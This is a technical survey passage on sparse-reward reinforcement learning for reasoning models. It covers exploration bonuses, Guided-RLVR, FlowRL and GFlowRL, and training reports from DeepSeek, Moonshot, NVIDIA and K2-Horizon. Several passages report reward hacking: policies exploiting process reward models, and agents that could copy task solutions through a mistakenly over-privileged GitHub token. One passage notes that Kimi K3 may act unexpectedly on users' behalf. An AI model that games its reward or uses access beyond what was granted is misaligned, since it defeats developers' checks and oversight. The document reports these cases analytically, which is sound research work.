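Classical reinforcement learning offers more selective bonuses. A count-based bonus rewards a state less each time the system visits it, e.g. in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. Complete texts almost never repeat, so nearly every answer would earn the same bonus and GRPO would learn nothing from it. A developer has to count something simpler, such as the final result. If eight failed attempts at the 24 puzzle give 23 five times, 25 twice and 20 once, the bonuses are 0.45, 0.71 and 1. The advantages are then nonzero, and the model learns to produce 23 less often. But there are many wrong results, and the bonus rewards a new wrong result as much as the right one. The model isn't steered toward 24 until an attempt succeeds and the checker rewards it.

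Curiosity bonuses instead reward outputs that are hard to predict. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, CDE, which bases the bonus on how improbable the response is and how uncertain the critic is. Improbable text can also be nonsense, so such a bonus has to stay small compared with the reward for success. Representation-based bonuses reward answers whose internal activations in the network differ from those of the other answers in the group. In principle, this can distinguish a new method from a new wording of an old one.

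Bonuses meant to encourage variety don't always do so. Yang and colleagues compared plain GRPO with an entropy-based bonus and a representation-based one on 500 MATH problems. They measured how much the sentences differed between answers and what share of each answer's equations appeared in no other answer. Both bonuses produced less variety than plain GRPO on both measures, with either eight or 128 attempts per problem. The comparison covers only one model, and they were testing competitors to their own method.

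### Steering at uncertain sentence boundaries

That method, Guided-RLVR, uses a small network, the controller, to change the text at a few points during sampling. The controller acts only at the end of a sentence when the policy is very uncertain about the next token. It chooses a word that can redirect the reasoning, such as "However" or "Wait", and raises that word's probability to about one half. Eight of the ten attempts in each group get this guidance. The controller and the policy then learn from the same advantages.

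Because the controller leaves most tokens alone, it avoids much of the damage from adding randomness at every position. With 128 answers per problem, the measure of sentence variety was 0.70, against 0.60 for plain GRPO, and the share of unique equations was 16%, against 13%. Yang and colleagues tested two models, each with GRPO and DAPO, and across the four combinations Guided-RLVR's average performance in mathematics and programming was 1.1 to 2.8 points above the strongest alternative. It also had the highest pass@128, or tied for it, on three sets of competition problems.

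Some of the gain may come from extra supervision, since the controller was first trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other methods had no such training. Sampling with the controller also makes the training data differ from what the policy would write, and the update does not correct for this. For example, if the policy gives "However" a probability of 0.01 at some point and the controller raises it to 0.5, the word appears there 50 times as often as the policy would write it.

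Guided-RLVR adds a bonus for reasoning that makes the correct answer more predictable, but only successful attempts can receive it. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so neither the policy nor the controller learns. Steering can make a first success more likely, but the controller cannot learn which words help until one occurs.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

GFlowNet-style training aims for variety through its objective instead of adding a bonus. FlowRL, an early application to reasoning models, trains the policy so that a rewarded answer becomes more likely by a fixed factor, compared with the starting model. For an answer $y$ with reward $r$, it minimizes

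$$\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta r\Big)^2$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term for the prompt. The loss is zero for every answer when $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\beta r}$. With a binary reward, two correct solutions then keep the same relative probabilities they had in the starting model, so neither crowds out the other. This is also the best policy for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $1/\beta$. The two approaches differ in how they train toward it.

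The target limits how far training raises very small success rates. If $e^\beta$ is 1,000, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 50%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.1%.

FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate $Z(x)$. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *GFlowRL* that this network made training unstable. In a published FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. Replacing the network's output with random numbers did not reduce accuracy (36.2%, compared with 35.6% with the network). GFlowRL therefore estimates $\log Z(x)$ from the average over the attempts in each group.

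With this change, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 144 points above FlowRL's model of the same size. Training was also stable in larger models on which FlowRL did not converge. These models already reason well, so the results are weak evidence about training when successes are very rare.

GFlowRL's formula suggests that it would help little when every attempt in a group fails. At the start of training, the policy equals its frozen copy, and the update weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The weights in an all-fail group are therefore zero. Later in training, such a group only pulls the policy back toward the starting model. This is consistent with the arithmetic experiment by Edward Hu and colleagues, in which a GFlowNet did worse than PPO when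 it had no worked solutions to start from.

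## What developers report from large training runs

Companies and research institutes that train large models often describe the process in technical reports. These reports are good evidence of which methods developers use, but they seldom show which step made a run succeed. A large run costs too much to repeat with one step left out, developers change many things at once, and they are more likely to publish a success than a failure.

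### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter base model, using reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

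The model already succeeded fairly often at the start. If every training question had the model's initial AIME success rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain a success. This is only a rough guide, because questions vary in difficulty and AIME was a test rather than the training set. DeepSeek's reasoning data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. Random guessing would produce a correct answer in at least 88% of groups on these questions, although a lucky guess teaches the model little about reasoning.

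DeepSeek gave correctness and format equal weight in the reward. The model received the format reward when it put its reasoning and final answer inside the required tags. A group of sixteen wrong answers can therefore still produce an update if the answers differ in format, but that update teaches the model to use the tags rather than to solve the problem.

DeepSeek says the base model could produce plausible solutions because its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Only the last stage of R1-Zero's training was therefore free of example solutions. Its results are strong evidence that outcome rewards can greatly improve a model that sometimes succeeds, but they provide little evidence about a model that almost never does.

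### Smaller models

DeepSeek first tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and the extra reasoning did not make them more accurate. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek recommends large base models for this kind of training.

Another of DeepSeek's runs succeeded with 7 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. That run started from Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps. The instruction-tuned version of that model scored 7.9%. Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as size, since both raise the chance of a first success. But repetition in long answers can also stop a model from improving, even when it succeeds often enough to learn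 from, so the two early failures are weak evidence about sparse rewards.

DeepSeek found that imitating a stronger model worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of the same size reached 47.0%. Imitation requires a stronger model that can already solve the problems.

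### Example solutions before reinforcement learning

Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of example solutions, a step it called a "cold start". DeepSeek describes the motivation as mainly "product-driven", although the name suggests a remedy for sparse rewards. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make the examples, DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style.

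The table shows accuracy in percent at each stage. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| Base model after the cold start | 59.0 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| After broader fine-tuning | 78.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
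| Final R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

After training on the examples alone (the cold start), the model scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics but higher in programming. DeepSeek attributes the lower mathematics score to the small number of examples, and later training made up the difference. The gain on hard problems fits the idea that examples help where successes are rare. But the score rose by even more percentage points on medium problems, which R1-Zero already solved more than half the time, so the examples must also have helped in other ways.

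DeepSeek also argues that fine-tuning on human solutions can limit a model, because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. DeepSeek's cold start largely avoided this problem by using examples that came from R1-Zero's own successful solutions. PrefixRL similarly reuses solutions the model has already found.

DeepSeek's report is unusual in describing failures. DeepSeek tried process reward models but gave up on them because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning, judge whether a step was correct, and stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. DeepSeek warns that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work. *VeriGate* later reduced reward model exploitation but did not eliminate it.

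### Dropping unsolved prompts, or postponing them

Several developers now remove groups whose attempts all receive the same score, as *DAPO* does. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a version of GRPO that removes these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full again. This version also omits the division by the standard deviation.

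*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how NVIDIA filters mathematics problems after each pass through the data, removing those that the model solved either always or never. Each problem it never solved has a 10% chance of returning, because the model may have since learned to solve it. About 90% of training samples then provide a useful signal. This method takes less compute than refilling each batch because it uses scores that training has already produced. NVIDIA reports that it made accuracy more stable, especially late in training, when the model solved more of the problems every time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing easy problems.

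A prompt with no successes may be too hard for now, or it may have a wrong reference answer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which introduced the Guru dataset, drops problems that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fails 16 times out of 16, treating them as potentially noisy. It also drops any that a weaker model solves at least 15 times in 16. The first rule also removes many sound problems, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time.

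Some evidence supports the suspicion about noisy problems. *LongZero* (2026), in which a model writes its own questions about long documents, found that questions the model always failed were often defective, in some cases because two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. The method keeps a question only after the model has answered it both correctly and incorrectly. Qwen3-8B kept 13.1% of its questions and a 4-billion-parameter model kept 17.7%. The discarded questions include some that were too easy, so these figures don't show how many were unsolvable.

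Faulty tests have the same effect in programming, because they can reject correct programs. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the results of 16 attempts to filter out programming problems with faulty tests. It also compares training with and without groups whose advantages are all zero. When those groups were included, training reward looked about the same, but performance on new problems became less predictable. The paper suggests that the zeros dilute the useful part of each update. The amount of dilution would also vary from batch to batch, because the number of these groups does.

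*K2-Horizon* (2026), on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes how the institute chose hard reasoning problems for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The institute made eight attempts at each problem and dropped the problems that were solved seven or eight times. After removing problems with errors, it trained on the 7,500 hardest of the rest.

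Most of those problems came from Guru, whose filter had already removed any problem that another model never solved. This safeguard is sensible because it lets a developer keep a problem that its own model always fails without assuming that the problem is sound. During training, *K2-Horizon* still discards groups with identical scores and samples replacements.

### Partial credit and length limits

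Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, uses right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning and agent tasks but gives partial credit for many visual tasks. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the reward for marking an object in an image increases as the mark overlaps more with the object's true position, and the reward for counting objects increases as the count gets closer to the right number.

Partial credit suits these tasks because a near miss usually means the model did something nearly right. If it counts 11 objects when there are 12, it probably missed one. In the 24 puzzle, an expression that equals 23 may be no closer to a solution than one that equals 5, so partial credit for getting close to 24 could reward the model when it has made no progress.

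Moonshot also exempts hard problems from its limits on answer length. During alternate phases of training, a correct answer that exceeds a token budget earns no reward, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem is above a threshold. Without this exemption, some rare correct answers to hard problems would earn no reward. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, this schedule reduced output length by 25% to 30% with little effect on accuracy.

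Partial credit can also train a model not to attempt hard problems. For factual questions that have an answer, *K2-Horizon* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for "I don't know". The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right is above 25%. This is intended for factual questions, where guessing is undesirable. On a hard mathematics problem with a success rate of 1%, the same reward would train the model to stop attempting a solution.

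### Training without a critic

In the runs described here, DeepSeek, Moonshot, NVIDIA, *Olmo 3* and *K2-Horizon* compare attempts at the same prompt and do not use a critic. Besides PPO's sensitivity to $\lambda$, DeepSeek cites the extra memory and compute a critic requires. It also reports that long reasoning makes the final score harder to predict because the model may later reject what it has written.

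Training without a critic also avoids the noise that a critic adds when every attempt fails. But these developers' choice to do so doesn't show that critics fail at scale, because none of them published a full-size run with a well-trained critic for comparison. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and ByteDance's *VAPO* both successfully trained 32-billion-parameter models with a critic.

### Agents that work for hours

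Each attempt at a long task takes a lot of time. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 32 one-hour attempts uses 32 hours of agent time, and 72% of such groups contain no success. In early 2025, DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

Moonshot used more than 51 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which an agent can run commands, to train and evaluate Kimi K3, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary of the company's technical report. Once a set share of attempts has finished, Moonshot's training system pauses the rest and resumes them in the next round, so it doesn't have to wait for slow attempts or discard them.

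*K2-Horizon* describes a similar system in which an agent may finish a task with newer parameters than it started with. The system discards any attempt that contains tokens from a policy more than five updates old. This keeps the data recent, but the longest attempts are the most likely to exceed the limit. If hard tasks take longer, the rule may remove some of the rare successes.

The institute trained separate versions of its largest model for different kinds of work. The table shows the average task reward for each of the three agents, in percent, before penalties.

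| Agent | Attempts per task | Reward | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work, such as producing documents | 32 | Graded by a language model | 69.3 | 80.3 |
| Tool use | 128 | Graded by programs and a language model | 47.3 | 53.0 |
| Web search | 32 | Right or wrong | 55.4 | 61.8 |

These agents all learned by imitation before training with sparse rewards. The base model had trained on examples of agents at work and other curated data, and Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on responses from earlier models and in-house specialists. Both developers did this to give the model a reasonable success rate before using reinforcement learning to improve it.

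The search result is weaker than it appears because the average excludes attempts that ran past the length limit, and the share of such attempts rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. With those attempts scored as zero, the average rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. The agent was running out of room for the pages it retrieved, which is a different problem from sparse rewards.

The knowledge-work agent provides better evidence that training can make unsolved tasks solvable. The share of tasks it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, while single-attempt success rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. Each measurement covers 250 groups, so unsolved tasks fell from about 23 to 5. However, the groups at the start and end contained different tasks, and an attempt counted as a success if a language model graded it above one half. The change is consistent with training expanding the range of tasks the agent can solve,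 but it does not settle the dispute about pass@k.

This agent also lost reward for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls, whether or not it completed the task. The share of attempts with a malformed or invented call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, mostly within 30 steps. The agent learned quickly from this frequent feedback to avoid these errors, but about half the rise in its total reward came from avoiding penalties. For the search and tool-use agents, the penalty applied only to correct attempts, so a failed search scored 0 whether or not its tool calls had errors.

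Kimi K3's rewards combine strict checks with graded scores. GPU code earns a score for correctness and speed, so working programs can differ in reward. A web project that does not build earns zero, so an agent that can't yet produce a working build would get the same reward for every attempt, however close it came.

After reinforcement learning, Moonshot combined nine specialized versions of K3 into one model. In this step, the final model generates its own attempts, and each token receives a reward based on how the probability the model gave it compares with the probability a specialist would give it. This provides feedback throughout a long task even when the attempt fails. But the method can only transfer what a specialist has already learned, so developers still have to train the specialist to succeed first.

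In its announcement of K3, Kimi (2026) describes tests that gave the model up to 24 hours to optimize code, and a 48-hour run in which it designed a chip. These demonstrations used the finished model, so they don't show that single training attempts lasted as long. The company also acknowledges that its emphasis on long, difficult tasks may lead K3 to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear.

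When honest successes are rare, an agent may find another way to earn the reward. During work on *K2-Horizon*, the institute gave its sandboxes a GitHub access token that mistakenly also gave access to the institute's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. A checker that tests only the result would reward a copied solution as much as an original one, so training would make copying more likely.
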